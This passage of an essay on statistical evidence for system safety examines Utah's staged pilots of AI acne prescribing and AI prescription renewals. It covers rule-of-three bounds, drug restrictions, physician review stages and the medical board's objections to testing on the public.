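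The condition that each run starts from a known state rules out most operating systems. A single run lasts from start-up to shutdown, perhaps for months, and its exact sequence of inputs will probably never recur. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because it uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers. A reactor protection system that resets after each demand can meet the condition, but someone has to examine its design to confirm that it resets. So a company that wants to rely entirely on the record still needs design evidence to show that the record applies.

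### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Medicine offers a way to collect the record in the new environment itself, by starting small. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported a starting price of $4.99 a month. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

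1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription, and both must approve it before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a person.

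To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 0.6 per cent of patients. An error that harms one patient in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance of not appearing among 500. The agreement target is looser still, since it allows 25 disagreements in 500 cases. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none contained a serious error, the bound would fall to 0.03 per cent, but only for patients and photographs like those tested.

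The restrictions on what the AI may do therefore matter more than the count. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, and fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Engineers put similar simple guards around components they don't understand.

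Suppose the wrong cream does a patient at most $200 of harm, counting irritation, wasted money and lost time. Even if the AI makes that mistake with 0.6 per cent of patients, the average loss is at most $1.20 per patient. Suppose instead that the AI could also prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, and that we count the worst error as a loss of $5 million. After the same 500 clean cases, the average loss could still be as high as $30,000 per patient. Lowering that limit to $1.20 would take 12.5 million clean cases.

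So 500 cases are roughly enough to trust the AI to choose between creams, but not to recognise everything that isn't acne, because the drug list doesn't limit the harm of a missed diagnosis. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can look like a pimple that won't heal. Nolla checks on patients weekly and refers those who don't improve to a clinician, which should catch many such mistakes. The monthly sample would catch few. If the AI treated 2,000 patients a month and made one unnoticed error per 1,000, reviewers would find about one every five months.

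In an earlier Utah pilot, the state had to decide which cases to count. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are permitted and describes the safeguards as meaningful, including physicians' review of the first 250 patients. But 250 prescriptions spread over 192 drugs average only 1.3 per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

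### Testing on the public

None of these practices relies on broad accuracy alone. In each, the track record supports a modest claim, and any stronger claim needs further justification.

| Practice | What the record supports | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | No rate before approval; 10^(−7) to 10^(−8) per hour after long service | Checks on development, expert judgement |
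| Sizewell B | About one failure in 1,000 demands, with help from code analysis | A simpler backup |
| Proven in use | A rate of 3/n, if the conditions hold | Evidence that the old record fits the new use |
| Utah acne pilot | Serious errors in under 0.6% of patients, after 500 clean cases | Low-risk drugs, fixed exclusions, physicians' review |

The main criticism of staged release is that the public takes part in the test. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that going ahead with the Doctronic pilot without consulting it "potentially places Utah citizens at risk". It argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical decision each time, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending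 the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that such agreements are meant to find out whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules.

After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But practitioners were still authorising every renewal, so this was mainly evidence about the AI and the practitioners together. The state also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited, which is needed to justify exposing them to a risk.

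Defenders of staged release can reply that everyone has to meet a new system for the first time, and that limited exposure caps the loss while evidence grows. The size of the stages does less to cap it than one might expect. After n clean cases, the failure rate may still be as high as 3/n, so a further m cases could bring up to

3m/n

failures on average. Going from 100 patients to 500 could bring 12 serious errors, and going from 500 to 10,000 could bring 57. If each stage is five times as large as all the earlier ones together, the limit is 15 failures every time, however long the record has become. The loss stays small only if someone notices the first failure and stops. Utah requires this. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

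Consent also affects how strong the criticism is. Nolla's patients agree to take part, and the office's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm. The first 100 patients are the best protected because two physicians check each of their prescriptions, so later patients take more of the risk. Pedestrians who shared the streets with Waymo's early driverless cars could not choose whether to take part, though the cars' later record was good.

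Some failures can do great harm even in the smallest trial. A single reactor can melt down, and a trial with one airliner still risks everyone on board. The office in Utah applies this reasoning when it says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do greater harm or harm that is harder to undo.

A small trial can also have large effects if a failure spreads. In 1995 a rabbit-killing virus that Australian scientists were testing in quarantine on Wardang Island, off South Australia, escaped to the mainland and spread across much of the country. Other failures appear only at full scale, so a small fleet can pass every stage without encountering them. One example is the backlog of requests when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

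Staged trials can also miss slow harm, because the stages end before the harm appears. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriage. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in those women's daughters until 1971. A trial with stages of four and eight weeks would have missed the cancer, and so would a ten-year trial.
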